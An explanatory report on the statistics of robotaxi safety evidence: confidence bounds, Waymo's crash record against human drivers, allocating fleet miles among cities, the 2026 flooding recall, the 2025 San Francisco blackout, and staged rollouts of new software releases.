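In the last row, the developer needs 95% confidence beforehand to end up with 95%, so the past driving has contributed almost nothing. The middle rows are more useful because a developer who starts with 82% confidence can reach 95% confidence for another stretch as long as the one just completed, then drive it and learn from the result.

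These multiples refer to miles, and a growing fleet covers them faster. With a fleet of constant size and k = 5, two clean months support the next ten. If the developer starts with no cars and adds them at a steady rate, a clean year supports only about another year and a half. In an example from Bishop and colleagues, quadrupling the production rate after five years shortens the period for which they have 95% confidence from 7.2 years to 4.5. A board could use this calculation to decide how quickly to add cars.

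The weak point is P, the confidence that the system has no dangerous fault at all. Bishop and colleagues don't think anyone is entitled to be 90% sure of this for a machine-learning system driving through San Francisco. They consider such confidence plausible for a simple, well-verified safety monitor on a crane in a factory or a truck in a mine, but not in general for cars on public roads. Robotaxis have a restricted operational design domain, but the streets within it are open to everyone, so they are closer to the public-road case.

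For the hard case, the paper proposes replacing confidence that the accident rate is zero with confidence that it is very low. In its example, a developer is 80% sure that its cars cause at most one accident per 100 million kilometres, and wants 90% confidence of no accident during testing. These figures support k = 3, so one car can run for the first month, three for the second and nine for the third. This method works only over short distances, here about a million kilometres, because even a very low rate eventually produces an accident. Beyond that, the developer needs further evidence, for example from simulation.

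The first accident also invalidates the argument, because it proves that the system has a fault. P falls to zero, and all the confidence based on it is lost. That seems right for a pilot service, where an early serious accident should cause alarm, but less so for a big fleet, which will have accidents even if its accident rate is acceptable. A fleet that exactly meets a target of one accident per 100 million miles has a 10% chance of an accident within its first 10 million miles, and about a 50% chance within 70 million. After the first accident, a developer needs methods that count accidents, such as the extended rule of three.

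### California's minimum test mileage

Under rules that California's DMV finalised in April 2026, a company must test its vehicles first with a safety driver and then without one before deploying them commercially. The law firm Covington puts the minimum test distance for light vehicles at 50,000 miles in each phase, or 100,000 miles in total.

With no injuries in 50,000 miles, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 60 injuries per million miles. Human drivers in Waymo's cities have about 3.8 injury crashes per million miles, including 0.21 that seriously injure or kill someone. A system with ten times the human rate of injury crashes would still have a 15% chance of completing the phase without one. A system with ten times the human rate of crashes causing serious injury or death would have a 90% chance of completing it without one of those. Combining both phases lowers the bound only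 to 30, even if miles with a safety driver ready to intervene count the same as miles without one.

Heavy vehicles need a million miles in total, 200,000 of them in California, which gives a bound of 3 per million miles. This bound is much better, but still more than ten times the human rate for serious injuries.

The 50,000-mile requirement can't show that a robotaxi is safe, so meeting it wouldn't justify a large fleet on the first day of service. It can catch a system that fails constantly, and it stops a company from launching with no local experience. The rules rely more on the safety case, which the DMV now has to evaluate, and on the DMV's power to refuse a permit if testing hasn't satisfied it that the risk is reasonable.

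### Miles driven by an older release

This arithmetic assumes that the system stays the same, but robotaxi developers keep changing the software. On a strict view, each change resets the count of miles to zero. *Collective Risk Minimization via a Bayesian Model for Statistical Software Testing* (Haensel, Adriano and colleagues, 2020) describes a method for estimating accident risk that requires repeating the whole assessment for each new software version. If the old miles don't count, road driving provides no bound on the risk of a new release, and the cap formula can't allow it any miles. Evidence from simulation and test tracks would have to justify its first miles on the road.

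By contrast, counting every old mile in full can hide a more dangerous release. Suppose earlier releases drove 200 million miles with two serious injuries, and a new release is ten times worse, at 0.1 serious injuries per million miles. It would cause an average of half a serious injury in its first 5 million miles. The combined injury rate would barely change, and the board might not notice the problem until the whole fleet was running the new software.

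Bishop and colleagues allow miles driven before a change to count if the developer can show convincingly that the change made the system no less safe. If that's true, any error is on the cautious side, because the new release is at least as safe as its record suggests. But this is hard to show. They warn that repairs to a machine-learning system may push its failure rate up and down without a clear downward trend.

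Researchers have tried to quantify the uncertainty. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes methods that combine evidence from driving before a change with an assumption of improvement, or with prior confidence that the software has no faults. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) gives an example in which a vehicle moves to a somewhat easier environment and handles 200 scenarios there without failure. Confidence in its safety is 84.4% with no earlier experience, and rises to 89.9% with 1,000 failure-free scenarios from the old environment. More old scenarios would add almost nothing, because the assessor's prior confidence, including confidence about the effect of the change, limits how far the figure can rise.

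A developer could make a similar adjustment crudely by giving old miles a fractional weight. If 30 million clean miles count as 15 million, the bound rises from 0.1 to 0.2, and the first 10% stage shrinks from 3 million miles to 1.5 million. The new release's own miles count in full. The developer still has to judge what weight to use for each release, because a revised map label is unlikely to warrant the same discount as a new planning system.

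California's permit rules make a similar distinction. Covington lists seven modifications that require an amended permit, including changes to the level of automation and the days of operation. Amending the permit requires additional mileage.

If Waymo's whole fleet ran a single release for six weeks, it would cover about 23 million miles. If no serious injury occurred, the upper bound on the release's serious-injury rate would be 0.13 per million miles. That is below the human benchmark of 0.21, but six weeks of driving would be far too little to distinguish an excellent release from one several times worse.

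### Waymo's record against human drivers

Waymo has by far the longest record of this kind, and its data hub compares that record with human driving in the same areas. The latest edition covers 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026: 92 million in Phoenix, 82 million in the San Francisco Bay Area, 67 million in Los Angeles, 21 million in Austin and almost 9 million in Atlanta.

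| Type of crash | Waymo's crashes | Expected for human drivers over the same miles | Reduction | 95% confidence interval for the reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | about 85% to 99% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | about 77% to 85% |
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | about 79% to 85% |

The counts follow from Waymo's published percentages and differences. The intervals treat the human rates as exact, so they show only the uncertainty from Waymo's small counts. All three comparisons include crashes that other road users caused.

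The reductions vary a lot by type of crash. Human drivers would have had about 404 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, while Waymo had 15. For front-to-rear collisions, the numbers are 169 and 88. Injury crashes involving pedestrians fell by 93%.

Waymo's researchers conducted most of these studies, including the human benchmarks. The first large study covered 7.1 million miles and found 80% fewer injury crashes, and a later one extended the comparison to 56.7 million miles, according to *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026). Both were peer-reviewed. The crash reports come from a federal database to which Waymo is legally required to report, and Waymo publishes its mileage. Outsiders can therefore repeat the calculation, but they have to trust Waymo's mileage figures.

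The reinsurer Swiss Re worked with Waymo on a separate study of insurance claims over 25.3 million miles. According to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing*, the study found 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer bodily injury claims than for human drivers generally, and 86% and 90% fewer than for recent cars with modern driver assistance. Claims data are useful evidence because insurers record claims for their own reasons, but a study made with Waymo isn't fully independent.

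Some of the choices behind the comparison favour Waymo. The human rate for injury crashes includes a correction for the roughly 32% that aren't reported to the police. Without it, the reduction would be about 74% instead of 82%. Nearly half of Waymo's miles are also driven empty, and an empty car has no occupants to injure. Waymo has a good answer to this, which is that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is aboard, and crashes with airbag deployments fell by just as much. Neither the correction nor the empty miles come close to explaining away the difference.

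The choice of benchmark matters more for approval. The benchmark here is the average human driver, including drunk and distracted ones, whereas Waymo's stated standard is a competent, safe driver. Waymo says it lacks the mileage data to calculate a crash rate for sober, attentive drivers.

Several comparisons between Waymo and human drivers are still inconclusive. Waymo has had no serious crashes in Atlanta, but human drivers would be expected to have had only about 1.9 over the same miles, with a 15% chance of having none. The data hub displays this as a 100% reduction. Three months earlier, the expected number was 1.2, according to CleanTechnica's *Waymo Shares Stunning Safety Update* (2026). The Austin result is borderline. Among crashes with airbag deployment, the differences for head-on and secondary collisions aren't statistically significant either.

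The most important gap in the evidence concerns deaths. Waymo says it hasn't driven enough miles to compare fatal crashes separately, and includes them with serious injuries. At the national death rate that Kalra and Paddock used, about three deaths would be expected in 271 million miles, so even a record with no deaths would be only just distinguishable from average driving. The comparison also leaves out freeways because there are too few miles of data.

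Waymo (2025) stopped comparing minor-damage crashes with human crash data for a different reason. In June 2025 NHTSA changed its reporting rules so that companies must report some kinds of minor crash more often than others, and no human data have the same bias.

The data hub also combines all of Waymo's software releases. Waymo explains that splitting the miles by release would weaken the statistics, and says its internal approval process addresses whether a new release is safe. Combining releases is reasonable for measuring the service's overall effect, but the 95% reduction therefore doesn't describe the software the cars are running today.

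If the Safety Board accepted the combined record anyway, three serious crashes in 271.3 million miles would give an upper bound of about 0.029 per million miles. With a tolerance of 0.5 expected serious crashes, the fleet could drive about 17 million miles, or about a month's driving. A full quarter of 50 million miles would produce an expected 1.4 serious crashes at the upper bound, which is above the tolerance. Even with this record, the case for driving that much rests on the comparison with human drivers, who would have about 10 serious crashes over the same distance.

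## Dividing the mileage among cities

Waymo has far more driving experience in some cities than in others, with about ten times as many miles in Phoenix as in Atlanta. The Safety Board can take this into account when it divides a release's permitted miles among the cities.

### Why the same ODD carries different risks

Weather, roads and traffic within a release's operational design domain (ODD) differ from city to city, so Favarò and colleagues want the split of miles to reflect each city's "areas of maturity, areas of known limitations, and areas of uncertainty".

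A known limitation should be treated differently from uncertainty. If engineers know that the software handles steep, narrow streets badly, they should expect more crashes in a hilly city until somebody improves the software, however much the fleet drives there. If they just have little experience of the city, its true crash rate may be acceptable even though the upper confidence bound is high, and further driving can lower that bound.

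Human crash rates vary by city and time of day. In Waymo's *Not All Miles are Equal* (2026), which summarises two peer-reviewed studies, drivers on surface streets in Memphis had 8.4 times the fatal crash rate of drivers in Boston. A national average would overstate the danger in Boston threefold and understate it in Memphis by about as much. Between midnight and 4 a.m., human crash rates in four of Waymo's areas were 2 to 6 times the average. Waymo does four times as large a share of its driving overnight as human drivers do.

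A robotaxi's own risk may vary less from place to place and hour to hour, but the car shares the road with tired and drunk drivers.

### Splitting five million miles between two cities

Suppose a developer runs the same release in two cities. Its cars have had 4 serious crashes in 20 million miles in City A and none in 0.5 million miles in City B. With four crashes, the 3 in the rule of three becomes 9.2, so the upper bound for City A is 9.2 ÷ 20, or about 0.46 serious crashes per million miles. For City B, it is 3 ÷ 0.5, or 6 per million miles.

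City B looks thirteen times as dangerous as City A, almost entirely because its true rate is so uncertain. The cars would have had a 90% chance of a clean record so far if that rate were 0.2, the best estimate for City A, and still a 37% chance if it were ten times higher.

The developer now has 5 million miles to allot for the next quarter:

| Miles in City A (millions) | Miles in City B (millions) | Expected serious crashes if both rates equal their bounds | City B's bound afterwards, if it has no serious crash |
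|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 2.3 | 6 |
| 4.75 | 0.25 | 3.7 | 4 |
| 4.5 | 0.5 | 5.1 | 3 |
| 4 | 1 | 7.8 | 2 |
| 2.5 | 2.5 | 16 | 1 |

Moving 100,000 miles from City B to City A lowers the bounded total by about 0.55. A developer that cared only about this total would send every car to City A, but it would then learn nothing about City B that year. Driving in City B is the only direct way to find out whether a larger service there would be safe.

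These totals assume the worst rates the evidence allows. If the true rate is 0.2 in both cities, the expected number of serious crashes is 1 in every row.

A board that tolerates 0.5 expected serious crashes a quarter in City B could allow only 0.5 ÷ 6 ≈ 0.083 million miles there each quarter, or about 83,000 miles. At the average mileage of Waymo's cars, that is enough for seven cars. A company can hardly run a taxi service with so few, so in practice it has to count some of its experience in City A as evidence about City B.

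### How evidence carries over

The crudest method is to give miles from City A a fractional weight, as a developer might do with miles driven by an older release. With full weight, City A's whole record counts toward City B, and City B's bound drops to 0.45. If each mile and each crash in City A counts as a tenth, the bound is about 1.5. With no weight, it stays at 6. The bound therefore depends more on the choice of weight, which is a judgement, than on anything the cars have done in City B so far.

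Developers can reduce the guesswork by separating the driving into situations. A car's operating profile is the share of its miles driven in each situation, such as heavy rain. Suppose the cars in City A have 0.1 serious crashes per million miles in ordinary conditions and 2.1 in heavy rain, and drive 5% of their miles in heavy rain. Their overall rate is 0.95 × 0.1 + 0.05 × 2.1 = 0.2 per million miles. If weather records suggest that the heavy-rain share in City B would be 15%, the predicted rate there is 0.85 × 0.1 + 0.15 × 2.1 = 0.4.

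Once cars are driving in City B, the board can correct the profile quickly, because every mile adds data to it, whereas serious crashes are rare. If 25% of the miles turn out to be in heavy rain, the prediction rises to 0.6, and the board can cut City B's miles by a third before anybody has been hurt. It should be careful with the seasons, though, because a profile from a dry summer doesn't predict November well. The method also fails for conditions that City A never has, since miles driven in Phoenix, for example, can't be used to estimate a crash rate for snow.

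Chen, Scanlon and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamic Benchmarks*, apply the same reweighting to human drivers. All of them work for Waymo. They divide each county into cells of about 1.27 square kilometres, calculate the human crash rate in each cell, and average the rates using Waymo's miles as the weights:

benchmark = Σ (Waymo's miles in the cell × human crash rate in the cell) ÷ Waymo's total miles

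The analysis used 21.9 million miles up to June 2024 to estimate the crash rate that human drivers would have had if they had driven in the same places as Waymo's cars. In San Francisco, this adjustment raised the human rate of police-reported crashes by 38%, from 5.86 to 8.08 per million miles, because robotaxis spend more time in busy commercial districts. In Maricopa County, which includes Phoenix, the rate rose 14%, from 4.31 to 4.91. In Los Angeles, the rate of police-reported crashes rose 21%, but the rate of crashes with serious injuries barely changed.

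Adjusting for time of day had a smaller effect. Chen and colleagues could do this only for San Francisco, where it raised the human rate of police-reported crashes by 7% and of crashes with airbag deployment by 16%.

Waymo's San Francisco service shows that a good safety record in the easier parts of a city may be weak evidence of safety in the harder parts. Waymo drove most of its first 100,000 miles there in the Sunset, a neighbourhood with lower human crash rates than the rest of the city. The human benchmark, adjusted for where Waymo drove, was therefore below the city average at first. It rose above the average as the service spread to the northeast, and levelled off once the pattern of driving settled. In Phoenix, Waymo's older Chrysler minivans drove only in the suburb of Chandler, where the adjustment was about 1%, while the Jaguars that replaced them covered a wider and riskier part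 of the city.

A developer could use these benchmarks to predict crashes in a new city by assuming that its cars crash at the same fraction of the human rate in every city. Waymo has had 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers overall, so if humans in a new city have 5 injury crashes per million miles, the prediction for Waymo would be 0.9 per million. The assumption is plausible for crashes that other drivers cause, since those should be more common where people drive badly. It is much less plausible for crashes caused by weaknesses in the software, which don't depend on how well people drive.

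The public data allow only a rough check. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing* has counts of 648 crashes, of all severities, that Waymo reported in four areas between June 2025 and April 2026, with an estimate of about 116 million miles over that period. The paper divides these miles according to each area's share of Waymo's cumulative driving up to the end of 2025. That gives too few miles to areas where the service has grown lately. Waymo's data hub makes it possible to calculate shares for the first half of 2026 instead:

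| Area | Reported crashes | Crashes per million miles, cumulative shares | Crashes per million miles, early 2026 shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 134 | 2.9 | 4.5 |
| San Francisco | 254 | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| Los Angeles | 186 | 7.2 | 5.0 |
| Austin | 74 | 10.2 | 5.7 |

Austin looks three and a half times as dangerous as Phoenix with cumulative shares, but only slightly more dangerous with the more recent shares. The right figures probably lie in between. With the recent shares, San Francisco's rate is about 1.6 times that of Phoenix, which matches the ratio between the adjusted human benchmarks for the two areas. This supports the fixed fraction only weakly, because the rates depend heavily on the mileage estimate.

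The biggest gap in Chen and colleagues' analysis is that it doesn't adjust for weather. Waymo's cars stop operating when fog, rain or blowing sand exceeds certain thresholds, and nobody has data on how much people drive in such conditions.

Testing has to cover situations that are rare or missing in the old city. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022) reports that Waymo opened in San Francisco and downtown Phoenix with the same hardware and software it used in Chandler, and tested the system in conflict scenarios chosen with the new areas in mind.

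### Local hazards and shared defects

Spreading a fleet over many cities limits how many cars a local problem can affect. A bridge closure in Austin, for example, doesn't affect cars in Los Angeles. But if all the cars run the same software release, any defect in it is present in every city.

A standard formula separates the two effects. Suppose the crash rate in each city may turn out higher or lower than the developer predicted, and that this error has the same variance, σ², everywhere. Let ρ (rho) be the correlation between the errors in any two cities. It is 0 if a bad surprise in one city tells the developer nothing about the others, and 1 if all cities turn out equally bad. If the fleet drives the same number of miles in each of n cities, the variance of the average error is:

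σ² × [ρ + (1 − ρ) ÷ n]

This follows from writing out the square of the average. It has n terms equal to σ² and n × (n − 1) terms equal to ρσ², all divided by n². As n grows, (1 − ρ) ÷ n shrinks towards zero, but ρ stays where it is:

| Correlation (ρ) | 1 city | 5 cities | 15 cities | Unlimited cities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.07 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.28 | 0.16 | 0.10 |
| 0.3 | 1 | 0.44 | 0.35 | 0.30 |
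| 0.8 | 1 | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.80 |

The numbers are multiples of σ². With a correlation of 0.3, going from one city to five removes more than half of the variance, and the next ten cities remove little more. Each city's error can be modeled as the sum of a local part, with variance (1 − ρ)σ², and a shared part, with variance ρσ². Local errors partly cancel when the developer averages them, but the shared part is the same in every city, so averaging doesn't reduce it. Likewise, averaging over thousands of running copies of one AI model doesn't reduce the error they share.

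When mileage is uneven, the sum of the squared mileage shares replaces 1 ÷ n, which weakens the protection further. For the five areas in Waymo's record, the sum is about 0.27, so they diversify the fleet about as well as three or four cities with equal mileage would.

Expected harm depends only on the miles and the rate of harm in each city, so spreading the fleet can reduce variance without reducing expected harm. It makes a very bad year less likely, but it may also make a year with at least some harm more likely. Suppose a defect appears only in a kind of storm that each city has a 10% chance of seeing in a given year. If the fleet is in one city, the defect will probably stay hidden that year, but if it is spread across fifteen cities with independent weather, there is a 79% chance that at least one will see such a storm.

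A developer can respond to a hazard in one city by cutting miles there or keeping its cars off certain roads, and continue operating elsewhere. If a defect is shared across cities, the developer has to fix or withdraw the release, or find out which conditions trigger the defect and avoid them everywhere.

### The flooding recall of 2026

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car in San Antonio came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that it might not be able to cross, slowed down and drove in anyway. The water swept it into Salado Creek, but nobody was hurt.

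The flood was in one city, but Waymo's recall covered 3,791 vehicles of both generations, and the company put the share with the defect at 100%. A car in Phoenix would have made the same mistake, but it would rarely have encountered a flood. The cars' operational design domain (ODD) included rain, and one city got a kind of rain that they couldn't handle. This closely resembles the rainfall example in Waymo's 2025 paper.

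Waymo had no software fix ready, so it used a scope restriction, barring the approved system from some roads and conditions. On the day of the incident, it tightened its weather controls and changed its maps to keep the cars away from faster roads at times and places with a higher risk of flooding. The Safety Board decided on the recall four days later. NHTSA accepted the restriction as an interim remedy, and its letter *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026) required Waymo to file an amended report describing the final remedy.

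The restriction works like a fine-grained allocation of miles, with the allowance set to zero for certain roads at certain hours and unchanged elsewhere. A developer can impose it within a day, whereas rewriting how the software assesses water takes much longer. But the restriction protects people only if the developer can predict where the water will be.

A month later, during heavy rain in Atlanta, a Waymo stalled on North Avenue with water nearly up to its headlights, and another repeatedly tried to drive through flooded streets with a journalist on board, according to AccuWeather's *Waymo suspends robotaxi service in 6 cities after floodwater incidents* (2026). All the cars had received the interim remedy by then. It may not have covered these streets, because it targeted faster roads, or the weather controls may have reacted too late.

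Waymo then paused the service in Atlanta, Nashville, San Antonio, Houston, Dallas and Austin, and resumed it in some of them within days. It also said it would limit access to areas where flash floods could occur. It kept operating normally elsewhere, apart from a separate pause on freeways. This was a sensible use of location, because every car had the defect but the weather that triggered it was forecast for only one part of the country.

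The benefit of a local pause also depends on when it starts. Before a storm in the San Francisco Bay Area on 18 November, Waymo reduced the number of cars on the road but kept the service going, a spokesman told CBS News. San Francisco got 2.31 inches of rain that day, not far below its average for the month. Waymo suspended the service after 11 a.m., and the mayor, Daniel Lurie, said that at least five cars had got stuck in flooded streets, according to Infobae's *Una tormenta histórica inundó San Francisco y dejó robotaxis de Waymo varados* (2026). Five days later, with more storms on the way, Waymo stopped the service at 4 a.m., before the worst of the rain, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo pauses service ahead of San Francisco storms* (2026).

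Putting fewer cars on the road reduces the number that can get stuck, but only a complete pause reduces it to zero. Waymo paused its Bay Area service for a flash flood warning on Christmas Day 2025, according to KTVU's *Waymo pauses San Francisco service amid severe weather*, so it had this option months before the recall. The hard part is deciding when a forecast is bad enough to justify a pause.

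### The San Francisco blackout of December 2025

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a PG&E substation cut power to almost a third of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark. Waymo's robotaxis stopped at junctions across the city, although no one had crashed and the cars' software was mostly working as designed.

Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes they ask remote staff to confirm that it is safe to go, and wait for an answer. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company introduced these checks as a precaution during its early deployment. They worked well in smaller outages. During a larger outage one Saturday, the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals, but by evening the requests were arriving faster than staff could answer them.

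Waymo (2026) gave the details in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, one of the state agencies that regulate robotaxis. The first signals failed around noon, but the cars had few problems for some hours. At about 5 p.m. requests rose well above normal. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 p.m. and resumed it the next day in most of the city. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 of its vehicles drove in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or longer. In over 96% of cases the car eventually drove on by itself, and people had to retrieve the rest.

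Waymo's count of these stops includes cars waiting in ordinary traffic jams as well as cars at dark signals. The figure of more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis in some local accounts seems to be a count of stops rather than vehicles, because Waymo had only 829 vehicles in the area.

Even so, at least three Waymo cars obstructed emergency services, according to SFCTA, the county's transportation authority. They delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes and got in firefighters' way at two fires, including the substation fire. Officials said in KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* that city dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times and once waited 53 minutes.

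Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a failure of the cars' software. That seems right, and it explains why tests of individual cars would have missed the problem. A single car that requests help at a dark junction gets a quick response, so the failure appears only when hundreds of cars request help at once.

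Waits can grow suddenly once requests exceed what the remote staff can answer. Suppose the staff can answer 60 requests a minute. If 50 arrive each minute, waits are short. If 70 arrive, a 40% increase, the queue grows by 10 a minute, and after half an hour 300 stopped cars are blocking the city's streets. A mileage cap doesn't account for this, but a cap on the number of cars in a city could, if the developer tied it to the number of requests its staff could answer in an emergency. Waymo declined to tell the city how many remote staff it has for each car.

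Stalled cars can also trap each other. Bryant Walker Smith, a legal scholar writing for Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, noticed in pictures from that night that some robotaxis were blocking others. Clearing such a jam may require moving particular cars first, which is hard if the operator treats each car as independent.

This common-cause failure had a local cause, so spreading the fleet over more cities did help. Waymo had more than 2,500 vehicles at the time, and about two thirds of them were far from the blackout. In the variance formula, the correlation between cities was probably low that evening, but the correlation between cars in the same city was close to 1, so the 800 cars in San Francisco diversified the risk little more than a single car would have.

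The cities may be less separate than they look, however. If the same remote staff serve several cities, a backlog in San Francisco could also slow responses to cars in Phoenix. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) adds that the blackout also knocked out cellular networks, which the cars need to reach those staff. A bigger disaster could also hit several of Waymo's Californian service areas at once. Missy Cummings, a former adviser to NHTSA, wants the federal government to require backup remote operations for such cases, according to Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026).

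Waymo's remedies mostly reduce the number of requests for remote help. An alert now warns staff when requests about unlit traffic signals rise suddenly, and staff can mark a whole region as blacked out. Cars there then "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance", product director Chinmay Jain said at a city hearing (reported by Wang, 2026, in *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*). This should prevent the same queue of requests from forming again, but a wrong instruction would affect every car in the region.

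### Who bears the risk

San Franciscans bore much of the burden of what Waymo learned on the night of the blackout. Local News Matters sarcastically described the blackout as research and development that residents had provided to the company, on top of free roadside assistance from police and firefighters. Waymo then sent the improved software to its whole fleet, so people in Phoenix and Austin benefit from what it learned in an incident that delayed an ambulance in San Francisco.

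Favarò and colleagues say the mileage split isn't meant "to disfavor any one location." That doesn't resolve the complaint about outcomes, because a split can burden one city more than another even if nobody meant it to.

In the two-city example, a cautious developer might assign 4.5 million miles to City A and 0.5 million to City B. If the true rate in both is 0.2 serious crashes per million miles, the expected number of crashes is 0.9 in City A and 0.1 in City B. City A bears nine times the expected harm because the cars' long record there led the developer to assign it more miles. City B's residents get a safer service later, partly because of evidence from City A.

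Whether this is unfair depends on what the robotaxis replace. If they replace more dangerous human drivers, City A also gets most of the safety benefit, and City B is the one with reason to complain about the wait. This argument works for collisions but less well for blocked ambulances, since an ordinary driver stuck at a dark junction can move aside without waiting for a remote answer.

Waymo began in Chandler and the Sunset, which both had lower human crash rates than the areas it expanded to later. This is further evidence that it doesn't use the most dangerous streets for testing. But a low crash rate doesn't show whether residents agreed to have the cars there first.

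A city would have trouble judging the split for itself. Residents can look up how many miles Waymo has driven in their area, but not how many the Safety Board allowed there or how much risk the Board was prepared to accept. In its filing after the blackout, Waymo opposed a requirement to disclose later changes to its ODD publicly through the Commission, arguing that California's DMV already publishes a description of each company's ODD. Waymo released the figures on stoppages voluntarily, but maintained that its regular reports on them are confidential.

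## Rolling out a new release in phases

A phased rollout protects some people from a defect in a new release, at least for a while, because it keeps part of the fleet on the old release until monitoring has shown no problem. Spreading a fleet over many cities doesn't provide this protection if every car runs the same software.

### The plan and its stages

Favarò and colleagues don't publish the size or length of any stage in Waymo's rollout plans. For a fleet that drives 3.8 million miles a week, a plan might look like this:

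| Week | Share of cars in each city on the new release | Miles on the new release |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8% | 300,000 |
| 2 | 25% | 950,000 |
| 3 | 50% | 1.9 million |
| 4 | 100% | 3.8 million |

Before the first car gets the update, the plan also has to state which events the developer will count and how many of them would stop the rollout. Otherwise, people who have worked on the release for months can explain away a bad week.

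At the end of each stage, the developer compares the results with the performance it predicted at approval. It can also compare the updated cars with those still running the old release. This is useful in an unusually wet week, because both groups drive in the same rain. Waymo's paper mentions only the comparison with the prediction.

If the results look fine, the developer sends the new release to more cars. If they look doubtful, the developer can hold the rollout at its current share while engineers investigate. If they look bad, it can roll back by reinstalling the old release. Rolling back works only if the old release is still acceptable, and it removes all the new release's improvements along with the defect.

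Suppose a new release causes one extra serious crash per million miles. If the developer notices the problem and rolls it back after the first week, the expected number of extra crashes is 0.3, compared with 3.8 if the whole fleet had switched at once. If nobody notices, the phases only postpone the extra crashes.

### What 300,000 miles can detect

Suppose serious events normally happen once per million miles, and the new release doubles that rate. In a first phase of 300,000 miles, the expected number of serious events rises from 0.3 to 0.6, and the chance of seeing at least one rises from 26% to 45%. The worse release would therefore get through the first phase without a serious event more than half the time. If the developer rolled back after any serious event, it would also reject about a quarter of the releases that were no worse than before.

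Waymo's real rates are lower still, at 0.67 injury crashes per million miles and about 0.01 crashes with a serious injury or death. At the second rate, a first phase of 300,000 miles would have a 0.3% chance of including such a crash, or 0.7% if the rate doubled. The first phase therefore provides almost no direct evidence about serious injuries.

A longer phase would help, but it would have to be very long. Over 12 million miles, an event with a normal rate of one per million miles happens 12 times on average, or 24 times if the rate doubles. A developer that stopped the rollout at 19 events would stop 4% of releases with an unchanged rate and catch 87% of those with a doubled rate. But Waymo's entire fleet takes more than three weeks to drive 12 million miles, which is too much driving for a first phase.

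Developers therefore watch leading indicators, which are frequent minor events such as hard braking. The table shows how much easier it is to detect a doubling in an event's rate when the event is common. In each row, the developer pauses the rollout if the number of events reaches a threshold, which is the lowest count that a release with an unchanged event rate would reach no more than 5% of the time.

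| Normal rate per million miles | Expected events in 300,000 miles, unchanged release | Expected events, doubled rate | Count at which the rollout stops | Chance of catching the doubled rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 2 | 12% |
| 10 | 3 | 6 | 7 | 39% |
| 30 | 9 | 18 | 15 | 79% |
| 100 | 30 | 60 | 40 | over 99% |

These chances apply to one indicator, checked once. If a developer watches twenty unrelated indicators and accepts a 5% false alarm rate for each, the chance that at least one stops a good release is 64%. Checking the counts every day adds false alarms. The developer can require stronger evidence before an indicator stops the release, but then it will miss more real problems.

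Splitting the first phase among 15 cities also has a drawback, because each city gets only 20,000 miles. If an indicator event occurs 100 times per million miles, the expected count is 2 per city, and a city where nothing has changed will have 4 or more about 14% of the time. The first phase can therefore show that a release is worse across the fleet, but it has little chance of showing that the release is worse in a single city such as Austin.

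### When the indicator improves and safety doesn't

A leading indicator is only useful if it rises and falls with serious harm, and a new release can change that relationship. Suppose cars running the old release brake hard 100 times per million miles, and one in 100 of those hard stops ends in a serious crash. Cars running the new release brake hard half as often because they react later, but one in 25 of their hard stops ends in a serious crash. The indicator improves by 50%, while serious crashes double from one to two per million miles.

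Conversely, a more cautious release may brake hard more often but hit fewer people, and a developer that relied on hard braking as an indicator would roll it back.

Waymo's reviewers already see some frequent measures before approval in the "hillclimbing report", a collection of indicators that Waymo compares between releases to confirm that the software is improving. The report is for information only and isn't one of the twelve formal criteria. Favarò and colleagues say these metrics aren't meant as a formal optimisation target, but also call them goalposts to move the software toward. As engineers work harder to improve a particular metric, it is likely to become a poorer guide to the rest of the software's performance.

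An indicator also has to cover the kind of mistake the new release makes. A car that pulls away smoothly past a stopped school bus doesn't brake hard or touch anything, so the monitors could look normal unless somebody had decided beforehand to count school bus encounters.

### Using the results to set the next phase

The stages in the sample plan have fixed sizes, whatever happens in the first week. Zhao, Liu and Deb (2019), in *Safely and Quickly Deploying New Features with a Staged Rollout Framework*, describe a way to base the sizes on the results. They worked at Uber and wanted to release app changes without unknowingly causing problems such as preventing customers from ordering rides.

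Their system randomly assigns some users to the new feature and an equal number to a control group that keeps the old version. It then checks for differences continuously, with a statistical test designed for repeated checking, so that frequent looks don't produce extra false alarms. If the new feature is clearly worse, the system raises an alert and the rollout can be reverted. If there is no alert, the feature may still be harmful in a way that the test can't yet detect, so a separate rule limits how many users get it next:

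Pr(N × δ ≤ −C | D) ≤ R

Here N is the number of users who will have had the new feature by the end of the next phase, and δ (delta) is the difference it makes per user, which is negative if it does harm. C is the largest loss the developer will tolerate, D is the data so far, and R is the accepted probability of a loss of C or more. For example, the developer might accept a 10% chance of losing 1,000 or more orders.

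To turn the rule into a number of users, Zhao and colleagues treat the uncertainty about δ as a normal distribution with mean m and standard deviation s. There is a 10% chance that δ lies below m − 1.28 × s. The developer makes sure that even at this pessimistic value the loss doesn't exceed C, which gives:

largest total number of users = C ÷ (1.28 × s − m)

The next phase is this total minus the users who already have the feature, or zero if the result is negative.

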